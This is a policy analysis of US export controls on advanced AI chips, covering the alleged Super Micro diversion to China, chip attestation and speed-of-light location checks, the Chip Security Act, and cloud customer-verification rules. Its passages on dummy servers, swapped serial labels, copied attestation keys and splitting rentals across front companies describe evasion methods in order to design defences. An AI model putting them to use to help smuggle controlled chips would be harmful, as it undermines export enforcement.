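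Daniel Newman, who runs the technology analysis firm Futurum Group, says that the government keeps changing its policy. He told the New York Times that regulators should say exactly what they want, in an industry where "checking the box was sufficient".

A seller does not need the police's powers, because it can turn down an order without proving a crime. It can require documents as a condition of sale and reject the order if the buyer refuses to provide them. Sometimes the seller deals directly with the party deceiving it, as the hardware company did with English and a supplier in North Carolina did with Hao Global.

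Members of Congress from both parties think Nvidia did not try hard enough. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness" and said the company probably had controls fit for a maker of video-game chips. The Business Times reports that about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on its trade compliance team. It also reports that Nvidia chips kept reaching Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, after the date when Nvidia says it blocked the company.

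Huang testified that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China. Even if he is right, that would not by itself clear Nvidia, because US export rules treat awareness of a high probability of diversion as knowledge. On 30 November, three days before he testified, Nvidia announced that it was creating the post of chief compliance officer and promised to check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

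How thoroughly a buyer is checked should depend largely on the size of the order. Suppose a thorough check, with a site visit and an accountant's review of the buyer's payments, costs $50,000. That would have been 0.03 per cent of the price of English's $170 million order and about 0.7 per cent of the price of Lui's 27 servers. For a single server it would be around 20 per cent, which few sellers or buyers would accept. BIS could require the full checks above a fixed number of servers and basic identity and ownership checks below it, provided that sellers count repeat orders together. This would also give Newman the clear instructions he asks for.

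Such a rule would have to cover sales inside the United States. Janford and Hao Global could easily have shown that they were American companies, and the November 2026 rule's exemption for American-owned buyers makes companies like these more useful to smugglers.

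## Following chips after delivery

A buyer who passes every check before a sale can still move the chips afterwards. To detect this, a seller or an official has to find out where the chips are weeks or months later. They can read the serial numbers on labels, query an identifier built into each chip, inspect the site, or time how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server in a known place. The difference between checking a label and checking a machine was central to the Super Micro case, which is much larger than any of the front-company cases.

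### The Super Micro case

Super Micro, a Californian company, builds servers around Nvidia's chips. On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment against three people connected with the company. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member who ran business development, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The company is not a defendant, as it said that day in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

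Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as though for its own use. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth between 2024 and 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Many of the servers went from the United States to Super Micro's premises in Taiwan, and then to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics company allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes before they went to China. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The chips included H100s, H200s and the newer B200s, and neither the defendants nor Super Micro had a licence to send them there.

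As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Company-1 apparently lacked the data-centre capacity for everything it was buying, and Chang allegedly helped produce false leases to make it look as if it had enough. He also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. DIGITIMES reports that this was meant to avoid scrutiny of the data centres where the servers were supposed to be.

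The missing data-centre capacity should have been the easiest part to check. At the prices in the other American cases, $227,000 to $281,000 a server, $2.5 billion would buy about 9,000 to 11,000 servers. The true number was probably lower, because B200 servers cost more. But even 5,000 servers drawing 10 kilowatts each would need 50 megawatts, not counting cooling. The landlord and electricity checks described earlier would probably have exposed the false leases. The compliance team also needed the authority to keep a shipment on hold when a senior salesman objected. Liaw sat on the board and ran business development, so he had influence over the company and an interest in the sales.

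To satisfy the auditors, the group allegedly filled rented warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of Super Micro's machines. Super Micro audited one warehouse in August 2025. In December the Commerce Department also inspected Company-1's purchases, and Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same dummies for the visit. Surveillance cameras recorded the two men using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes. According to the indictment, as reported by The Indian Express, Sun made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection. The Justice Department's announcement does not state what the auditors or the Commerce inspectors concluded at the time.

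Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026, the day before the filing that AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) describes. He admitted conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. He also admitted a fourth count, concerning obstruction of justice, that was not among the charges announced in March. The court has set his sentencing for 8 September 2027, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. Chang had not yet appeared in court. Super Micro said in August 2026, after an independent review, that its current senior management had not known of the alleged scheme.

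Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026) and still denied the charges after Sun pleaded guilty (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). The accusations against Liaw and Chang remain unproved.

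### Serial numbers on labels

An inspector's cheapest way to identify a server is to scan the serial number on its label and look it up in the manufacturer's shipping record. A match proves that a label with the right number is in the building, but it identifies the server only if the label is still on the machine it left the factory with.

That assumption allegedly failed in the Super Micro case. An inspector who compared every sticker in the warehouse with Super Micro's records might have found that they all matched, because the numbers belonged to servers the company had sold to Company-1. Labels that tear when peeled off would have made the switch harder, but someone could still print a new label with a genuine number, so the inspector would also need to know what the original looked like.

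Labels still help officials sort a large delivery quickly, catch honest mistakes in the records, and choose which machines to test, but officials should not accept a matching label in place of a test.

### Identifiers built into the chip

Chip makers can also put an identifier in the chip itself, where software on the server can read it. A dummy server with no working chip can't return an identifier, so this check would have exposed Company-1's replicas as soon as an inspector tried to switch one on.

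A plain number is not quite enough, because someone can program an ordinary computer to display any number. A stronger check gives each chip a secret key that never leaves it. The check takes three steps:

1. The inspector's computer sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip combines the random number with its secret key and returns a signature.
3. The inspector's software tests the signature against the matching public key, which the chip maker has recorded.

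The check uses the same mathematics as a signed licence. Because the random number is new each time, replaying a recording of an earlier answer would fail. Engineers call this check remote attestation. According to *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the AI safety advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, Nvidia already markets it for protecting confidential data, and large cloud providers use it.

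If nobody has extracted the secret key, a correct signature proves that a genuine chip with that identity produced it. It doesn't prove where the chip was, since a server can forward the inspector's question over a network to another machine. An on-site inspector should therefore disconnect the server from outside networks before the test. Running a short calculation at full speed is a useful extra check, because a cheap substitute would be far slower than an H100.

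### How many servers an inspector must test

An inspection proves what was at a site on one day. A site may hold thousands of servers, so the inspector will usually test a random sample. If a share *f* of the servers are dummies, the chance that *n* random tests include at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^n, the formula used earlier for missing chips. With 5 per cent dummies and 59 tests, the chance is

1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 95 per cent.

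Fifty-eight tests would fall just short. If each test takes ten minutes, 59 tests take about ten hours, so two people could finish in a day. A larger site would not need more tests.

The calculation assumes that a test always recognises a dummy. If it does so only with probability *s*, the formula becomes

1 − (1 − f × s)^n.

Suppose the inspector looks inside the case and spots half of the dummies tested. The chance of finding one in 59 tests falls to about 78 per cent, and getting back to 95 per cent would take 119 tests. If the inspector only reads labels, and all the labels are right, *s* is zero, and so is the chance of finding a dummy, however many checks the inspector makes.

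Most of the servers shown to Company-1's inspectors may have been replicas, because the real ones had allegedly already gone to China. That would have made a replica easier to find than if there were only one in every 20 servers. If half were replicas, proper tests of five servers would have had a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one.

Sampling is less useful at small sites. If two of the 40 servers that Ternhill Cloud's subsidiary bought in the earlier example were dummies, the inspector would have to test 31 of the 40 to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one dummy, so it would be simpler to test them all.

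The inspector also has to choose which servers to sample, because an owner who picks them will pick real ones. An owner with two sites could move the same real servers from one to the other between visits, but built-in identifiers would expose this because the same chips would appear in both inspection records.

The servers photographed in the August audit were in a warehouse, which may not have enough power to run them. In such a case, an inspector can send a few randomly chosen machines to a nearby data centre and switch them on there. The storage also needs explaining, because AI servers lose value quickly as newer chips appear. Company-1 was apparently still presenting expensive machines in boxes in December, months after buying them. An honest company might be waiting for a building to be finished, but it could show the inspector that building.

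Advance notice also weakens inspections. Sun and the other broker prepared the dummies before the Commerce Department's inspection, so they evidently knew it was coming. A visit at a few hours' notice would have left them less time. BIS can't easily make short-notice visits abroad, because it normally needs the host government's cooperation. A manufacturer could include the right to make unannounced visits in its sales contract and send local staff.

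### Timing a reply

Location verification lets a seller check on a chip without sending anyone. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number and sends it back, and the landmark stops the clock. If the whole exchange took a time *t*, the signal travelled to the chip and back in no more than *t*, so the chip can be no farther away than

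d = c × t ÷ 2,

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond (a thousandth of a second).

This is an upper limit on the distance, and the chip is normally much closer. Signals in optical fibre travel at only about 200 kilometres per millisecond, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs some time to sign. Each of these delays the reply, which raises the limit.

Suppose Brackwater Compute's servers really are in Penang, and the landmark is in Singapore, about 600 kilometres away. If the cable between them is 900 kilometres long, the signal takes 9 milliseconds to go there and back. With one more millisecond for the signature, the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, and the formula gives

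d = 300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres.

Hainan, China's southern island province, is about 1,950 kilometres from Singapore at its nearest point, and Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so the reply shows that the chip is in neither place.

| Reply reaches Singapore after | Farthest the chip can be | Could it be in Hainan? | Could it be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 300 km | No | No |
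| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | No | No |
| 15 milliseconds | 2,250 km | Yes | No |
| 30 milliseconds | 4,500 km | Yes | Yes |

A 10-millisecond reply shows only that the servers are within 1,500 kilometres of Singapore, so they could be in Bangkok or Jakarta instead of Penang. If a second landmark, in Kuala Lumpur, gets its reply after 5.5 milliseconds, the servers must be within 825 kilometres of Kuala Lumpur, which rules out Bangkok and Jakarta.

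The CAIS Action Fund claims that timing can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 kilometres). Proving this from the speed of light alone would require a landmark within 80 kilometres to receive the chip's reply in about half a millisecond. That leaves the chip very little time to sign the reply, so such precision probably depends on assumptions about the cables. A seller in most of Malaysia or Indonesia only needs to know that a chip is not in China, so a much looser limit is enough. Northern Thailand is harder because it is within a few hundred kilometres of the Chinese border.

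The landmarks would not cost much. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that 100 to 500 of them would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million for the software that chips would need. The top of that range is about the price of 50 H100 servers.

CSIS also reports critics' warning that operators could deceive the system with private networks, relays and artificial delays. This objection is strong against systems that locate a chip by its internet address or estimate its position from delays, but much weaker against those that only set an upper limit on its distance. Adding a delay can make a chip in Penang look as though it might be in Shenzhen, but a chip in Shenzhen can't answer a query from Singapore within 10 milliseconds, because the signal would have to travel faster than light. The main weakness of the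 upper limit is that it depends on the secret key that identifies the chip. If someone copied the key to a device in Singapore, that device could answer on time while the chip ran in China.

Delays could still make the check less useful, because a smuggler's slow reply would be hard to notice if many legitimate data centres also replied slowly. A seller should treat a late reply as a failure to confirm the location and ask for another test or an inspection.

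### The Chip Security Act

The US government does not yet require exporters to do any of this. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to change that. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, shortly after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges, and the chairman of the House's China committee cited those charges in support of the bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

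The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips that go abroad or change hands there. The department could choose the mechanism. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, statements by companies, and signals that show a chip's location. Only the location signals would require anything of the chip itself. According to the CAIS Action Fund, an earlier version of the bill did not allow the department to require a kill switch, which would disable a chip remotely.

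The committee gave the department much longer than the original bill had, as Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, sets out:

| Duty of the Commerce Department | Bill of May 2025 | Committee text of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism | Within 180 days of the Act becoming law | Within one year |
| Issue a rule on reporting | Within 180 days | Within one year |
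| Assess stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Require stronger mechanisms that it finds appropriate | Compulsory | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

If the Act became law in December 2026, stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until December 2030, if ever.

The reporting rule is potentially the strongest part of the committee's text. CSIS describes the 2025 bill as requiring exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, but an exporter that never looks for it will rarely have any. The March text would require exporters to report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a barred country, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs.

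The Act was not yet law on 4 December 2026. Eastland reported in Business Standard that House and Senate leaders had agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, and that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last necessary consent the day before. Congress had not yet released or passed the final bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act's chances were good. People familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the text had changed very little.

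### The case against tracking

The chip industry's main public objection, made in the Semiconductor Industry Association statement quoted earlier, has been that the technology might not work. That is hard to reconcile with what Nvidia has reportedly told others. The CAIS Action Fund quotes the company as calling location software "technically feasible to develop" and reports working prototypes on H100s. According to Newsroom America, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not confirm his account, and Foster had nothing in writing.

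Trade associations also want the technology validated at global scale before the law requires its use. The CAIS Action Fund points out that this is circular, because nobody can test a global system before deploying it. A trial on the servers one manufacturer sells in Malaysia would be a sensible compromise.

CSIS points out that AI chips have no network connection of their own, and that some data centres stay off the internet for security. Owners also leave some chips switched off, so a chip that doesn't respond isn't necessarily missing. The Act's alternatives partly address these problems, since an inspector can visit an isolated site. CSIS was less convincing about the original 180-day deadline. It argued that major design changes take chip makers two to three years, but its own cost estimate for location checks includes a software update and some landmark servers, and no redesigned chip.

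The most important objection to tracking is that foreign customers may not trust the chips. CSIS fears they will see a tracked chip as a tool of the US government and buy from someone else. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing claims that it could be tracked or disabled remotely. Nvidia denied building in any such feature. CSIS also cites the Clipper chip of the 1990s, an encryption device with a backdoor for the US government. It gave foreign competitors a selling point, and the government eventually abandoned it.

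Comparing chip tracking to the Clipper chip is only partly fair, because the Clipper chip let officials read private messages, while a timing check reveals roughly where a chip is. Since November 2026, most buyers in Malaysia have needed a licence for even one server. If BIS accepted location checks in return for faster licences, many of these buyers might well prefer tracking to a longer wait.

### The case for a stricter law

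Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, thinks the Act is too weak. The committee's text refers to "periodic" audits, which need not be random or unannounced, and an owner who knows the date can prepare. Rehman notes that nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits as well as scheduled ones. The alleged preparations for the December inspection are good evidence for this argument. The Commerce Department could fix the problem without a new law, because the word "periodic" does not rule out random visits.

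The choice of mechanisms is a bigger weakness. If the department accepted company statements as sufficient, it would rely on the kind of document that Company-1 allegedly falsified. The CAIS Action Fund describes the earlier bill as accepting such statements only from American-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries that keep secure control of the chips. This gives some protection, but prosecutors' allegations against Liaw and Chang concern people inside an American company. A statement should at least come with the chips' identifiers and the results of tests on a random sample.

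Rehman also objects that the Act allows but does not require the Commerce Department to keep a record of where every exported chip is and who uses it. Without such a record, officials would have no list to sample from and would not know which chips had stopped reporting. The objection seems right, and it applies to every method of tracking.

Foster wants to go further and require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. He told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a bill in the new year under which the system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. A stolen or smuggled chip would presumably be much less useful. The requirement would also give whoever issued the licences power over other people's data centres, so the trust objection would be far stronger than it is against timing checks.

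### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced its own location software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. On 30 November 2026, it said it would make the software compulsory outside the United States for neoclouds, which are companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power. The software is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

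The customer installs a small open-source program on each server. The program reads operating data from the chips, without changing anything, and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Customers can use the service during BIS inspections to show which chips they have and where. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service estimates location partly from communication delays. According to TecnoAndroid, Nvidia has not specified how it will establish location during audits or when the requirement begins. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers who refuse.

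Fleet Intelligence is weaker on older chips. It supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but TecnoAndroid reports that it includes cryptographic attestation only for the last two. Most of the American smuggling cases involved the H100, the H200 or both, which are Hopper chips. For these chips, Nvidia has to rely more on data from a server that the customer controls.

The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far. One dishonest buyer, Company-1, could have owned nearly as many. At the prices used earlier, its $2.5 billion of servers would have contained roughly 70,000 to 90,000 GPUs, or somewhat fewer if many were B200s.

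A smuggler would probably leave the program off rather than send Nvidia false data, because that is easier. Nvidia therefore needs to follow up when servers do not report, even though, as CSIS points out, chips that have not been smuggled sometimes stop reporting too. Suppose a site should have 1,000 servers, ten of them have gone to China, and 5 per cent of the remaining 990 are off on a given day. About 60 servers will not report, and one in six of those is missing. An inspector who asks to see those 60 will find that ten are missing. Checking 60 servers at random across the whole site would give only about a 45 per cent chance of finding that any are missing.

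This works only if the servers are required to report. Nvidia's requirement applies to neoclouds, and a trading company that buys servers and keeps them in boxes may not count as one. Nvidia could instead require every server sold for use abroad, whoever buys it, to report from its declared location within, say, 60 days of delivery or pass an inspection. Then the servers that Company-1 bought in April and May 2025 should have triggered an alarm by about mid-July, a month before the auditors arrived at the warehouse.

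## What cloud providers must check and what they can see

A company barred from buying advanced AI chips can sometimes rent them in another country. Location checks would not catch this, because the chips stay where the seller sent them.

Until November 2026, US rules were much stricter about buying advanced chips than about renting computing capacity. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that a Chinese company's overseas subsidiary needs a licence to buy advanced chips, wherever it is, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). But as WilmerHale points out, BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its regulations because the provider ships nothing to the customer. A Chinese subsidiary in Penang might have needed a licence to buy one server but not to rent several hundred.

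### The scheme Egan and Heim proposed

Egan and Heim wanted cloud providers to run detailed checks only on customers using enough compute to train a frontier model. They suggested starting at the amount used for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a few models had used that much at the time. The government would review the threshold regularly and could lower it as better algorithms made each operation more useful.

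The threshold is a total number of operations, so a customer can approach it slowly. The provider would keep a running total and set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent. Suppose Brackwater Compute, the invented company in Penang, rents 1,000 H100s, and the threshold is 2 × 10^25 operations, which is close to outside estimates for GPT-4. At peak speed the chips perform 9.89 × 10^17 operations a second, so Brackwater would reach the threshold after

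(2 × 10^25) ÷ (9.89 × 10^17) ≈ 20.2 million seconds, or about 234 days.

The provider would get its warnings after about 117 and 187 days. If Brackwater had not completed the checks by day 234, the provider would cut it off. Egan and Heim expected few customers to approach the threshold this gradually. Buying computing worth tens of millions of dollars usually involves negotiating with a sales team, so the provider would know about most large users from the start.

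The customer would have to supply proof of incorporation, its registered address, its tax number and a list of its directors. Its key staff and beneficial owners would give their names, dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner, which is anyone who owns at least 25 per cent of a company or exercises substantial control over it. Five partners with 20 per cent each would all fall below the 25 per cent threshold, so the provider would also have to find out who runs the company.

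The provider would compare these answers with government registers at home and abroad. One American register that Egan and Heim hoped would help became much less useful in March 2025, when the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners to it. The provider would also ask what the compute was for, investigate whether the customer was subletting any of it, and keep a record of everyone it accepted or refused.

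Providers would have to report customers who match a high-risk profile set by the government. The warning signs could include directors with strong ties to a country of concern, unclear funding, large flows of data to or from that country, or a request for far more compute than current models need. Officials could then order the provider to suspend access. Egan and Heim also wanted BIS to require a licence before a provider could supply above-threshold compute to anyone on the Entity List, BIS's list of companies subject to special export restrictions.

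The history of similar rules for banks suggests that such duties need enforcing. US regulators did little to enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. Egan and Heim recommended substantial fines for cloud providers that deliberately broke the rules, and suggested rewards for employees who reported violations.

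### What a provider can see without asking

*Governing Through the Cloud* examines which facts a provider already has. Its findings, combined with those of Egan and Heim, look roughly like this:

| Information | Where the provider gets it | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Billing records | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Routine monitoring | Only by changing how the work runs, probably at a cost in speed |
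| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Sign-up and login records | Much of it |
| Code, data and models | Not normally visible | The provider has nothing to check |
| Beneficial owner | The customer, then company registers | Yes, for instance by using a front company |
| Purpose | The customer | Yes |
| The customer's own customers | The customer, if the contract requires it | Yes |

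Billing records are the provider's most reliable evidence of how much compute a customer used. The provider controls the hardware, so a customer cannot use 1,000 chips while appearing to use 100. The records also give an upper limit on the compute used to train any model there, but they do not show whether the customer trained one large model or ten small ones.

Operating data can help with that. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, and the chips exchange results in regular patterns. In one test, software trained on records of more than 3,000 computing jobs identified with 95 per cent accuracy which of ten model designs a job involved. But researchers had run most of those jobs themselves, and real jobs would be more varied. Even a 5 per cent error rate could be too high, because a provider that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of 1,000 innocent jobs would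 send a regulator 50 false reports. The paper sensibly recommends that providers ask large customers to declare what they are doing, check the answers against the operating data, and investigate any mismatch.

The provider cannot tell from operating data who owns the customer. It can see which bank account paid the bill, but the account holder may be paying on behalf of someone else. The customer's purpose is also hard to establish, particularly where the provider offers "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for the provider's staff to see the customer's data.

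The provider knows least when its customer is another cloud company. If Brackwater rents 1,000 chips and sublets them to 30 businesses, the provider sees one customer with a large, steady bill, and only Brackwater knows who the 30 businesses are. The provider can require Brackwater by contract to name them, but it then relies on Brackwater to check them honestly and competently.

### From keeping records to cutting off access

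Egan and Heim concentrated on identifying customers. *Governing Through the Cloud*, which they wrote with six colleagues, gives providers four roles: protecting models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers tell them, and enforcing rules. The duties would also apply to companies such as Meta that run large data centres for their own use, since a developer could otherwise avoid the duties by owning its chips. Companies that only sell access to a finished AI model would be exempt.

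Cutting a customer off is the most drastic way to enforce a rule. A provider could instead reduce the number of chips available, stop one job, or hold a request until the customer produces a missing document. If a customer says it is running a chatbot but its servers behave as though they are training a model, the provider should ask for an explanation first, because the operating data could be misleading. The provider has much less reason to wait if the customer has missed the deadline for proving its identity.

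### Earlier attempts to require customer checks

In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities, to stop foreign hackers from using American servers. The rule the department proposed in January 2024 would have required providers to record each foreign customer's name, address, source of payment, contact details and internet addresses, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

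The department does not appear to have issued a final rule. The proposed reports on training lost their main legal basis when Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025, though the 2021 order could still have supported the identity checks. Even a final rule would have covered only foreign customers, so a front company in Florida with American owners would have avoided the full check.

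SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, covered American customers too. Its identity checks would have applied to anyone renting enough compute to train a model with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Cluster operators would have had to ask about the customer's business purpose and source of payment, keep the records for seven years, and be able to shut down the customer's work promptly. Newsom objected mainly that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them, not to the customer checks. SB 53, the narrower AI law he signed in 2025, does not include those checks.

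Congress has concentrated on export controls. The Remote Access Security Act would extend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to cover remote use of controlled items, including through the cloud. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) explains that foreign entities would need a BIS licence for such access. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) supports the bill as a way to keep foreign adversaries from remotely using chips that they may not physically acquire. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*, and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee. It had not become law by mid-November and will lapse in early January 2027 if the Senate does not act.

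Since January 2026, anyone applying to BIS for a licence to export certain chips to China or Macau has had to affirm that military users and companies under specified US restrictions will not get remote access to the chips, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department revises license review policy for exports* (2026).

### The limit of 12 million TPP

BIS went much further in November 2026 with section 744.24 of its regulations, part of the same rule that introduced the five-country licences. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in certain countries. Katten's list of these countries includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The requirement applies even if the data centre is in Germany or Japan.

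The Vanguard USA repeats the estimate that the limit is about 750 H100s. Each eight-chip server has 126,656 TPP, so 94 servers (752 chips) stay just below the limit and 95 exceed it. For Nvidia's newer B300, the limit is 222 chips.

The limit is low compared with what frontier training requires. At peak speed, 752 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice as much computing power each year without a licence. *New BIS License Type C75*, a notice to exporters, described even that amount as well below what the most advanced models needed.

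Section 744.24 measures capacity at one time, while Egan and Heim's threshold measures total use over a period. A Chinese company that rents 10,000 H100s for a week exceeds the BIS limit, although it can perform only about 6 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the threshold in the Brackwater example. If the company instead rents 94 servers indefinitely, it stays within the BIS limit but could pass that threshold in just over ten months.

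An older rule still applies. BIS says exporters already needed a licence when a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's compute. *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* (Haslam, 2026) says Nvidia had reportedly told data-centre operators to get 51 per cent of their business from non-Chinese companies. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, the older rule alone would have let a Chinese company rent 5,000 without a licence. The new limit reduces that to about 750. In a data centre with 1,000 chips, the older rule is stricter, because it applies as soon as the company rents more than 500.

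BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which are separate sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot avoid the limit by dividing one customer's chips between two buildings.

Section 744.24 applies to exports and later transfers abroad, so it appears not to cover chips that never leave the United States. It probably would not apply to a Chinese company renting 1,000 H100s in Virginia. The 2024 proposal would have required the provider to identify that customer, and the Remote Access Security Act could let BIS require a licence.

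### Intermediaries and ownership records

The limit covers compute provided "to or for" a company from one of the listed countries, so renting through an intermediary does not avoid it. Katten explains that the limit also covers customers elsewhere who train models for such a company, take part in the training, or provide models to it. A Singaporean developer with no Chinese shareholders could therefore be covered if it used 1,000 H100s to train a model for a client in Shanghai. The data centre's operator would have to ask about the developer's clients as well as its owners.

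BIS expects the exporter's records of the data centre's customer checks to show whether people or companies from the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer. If the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the problem before shipping. The data centre therefore has a strong reason to cooperate, since it might not get the chips if it refuses.

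The duties continue after delivery. When an exporter ships without a licence, it must tell the recipient that a later change to a restricted use needs BIS's permission. If Larkfield Servers, the invented Texas company, sells 200 servers to a data centre in Japan, which rents 150 of them to a Chinese company two years later, BIS treats the rental as a new transfer. According to National Law Review, the owner or operator must then get the licence. Larkfield would not see the new rental contract, so it would have to rely on the data centre to notice the change.

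### Existing services and recommender systems

Data centres that already provided such access when the rule came out have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence. According to WilmerHale, this part of the rule does not define "significant" computing power, though BIS probably means the 12 million TPP limit. It also does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift.

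The rule exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content in online shops and on social media. Systems that generate text, images, video or software do not qualify. The supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much compute it gets and what checks the supplier made. Katten also found an inconsistency here, because the rule's introduction states that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence, so any company planning to rely on the exemption should ask BIS first.

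The exemption is also hard to enforce. A provider can count the chips a shopping company rents, but it normally cannot inspect the company's code to confirm that they are all ranking products. It could ask for a declaration and look for signs of large-scale training, but recommender systems need training too, so those signs would not prove that the company had broken the terms of the exemption.

### Ten thousand chips through 14 tenants

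Suppose Ternhill Cloud, the invented Ohio company, has expanded its Johor site to 2,000 eight-chip H100 servers. A Chinese developer wants to use 10,000 of the chips without a licence, so it rents them through companies in Singapore and Malaysia that take no more than 750 each. It needs

10,000 ÷ 750 ≈ 13.3, so at least 14 tenants.

Each tenant's bill is within the limit, but together the 14 tenants have more than 13 times the permitted capacity. Ternhill's American parent makes no difference, because section 744.24 has no exception for data centres that US companies operate. To apply the limit correctly, Ternhill has to find out that the tenants have a common owner or are all renting for the same company.

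Ternhill would miss all 14 if it checked ownership only above 750 chips. The developer would need at least 100 tenants to avoid checks on every customer with more than 100 chips, and 1,250 to avoid checks on every customer with more than one server. Each additional front company needs directors, a bank account and a believable business, so a low threshold for basic ownership checks makes splitting much harder.

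Splitting also gives the provider more chances to find something wrong. If each ownership check has a 20 per cent chance of exposing a front company, and the checks are independent, the chance of exposing at least one of 14 is

1 − 0.8^14 ≈ 96 per cent.

In practice the chance would be lower, because whoever set up the companies would probably use the same methods for all of them. Exposing one tenant also accounts for only 750 chips, so Ternhill would need to search its other accounts for the same directors, phone numbers, payers or login addresses. The payers could be more useful to check than the owners, since a front company's owner on paper may have no visible connection to the developer.

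The developer's use of the chips might also reveal the connection. Training one model on all 10,000 would require the tenants' servers to exchange results constantly. Providers normally keep tenants' networks apart, so Ternhill would have to connect them or would at least be able to see the traffic. If the developer used the chips to answer users' requests, the tenants could work separately and this evidence would not exist.

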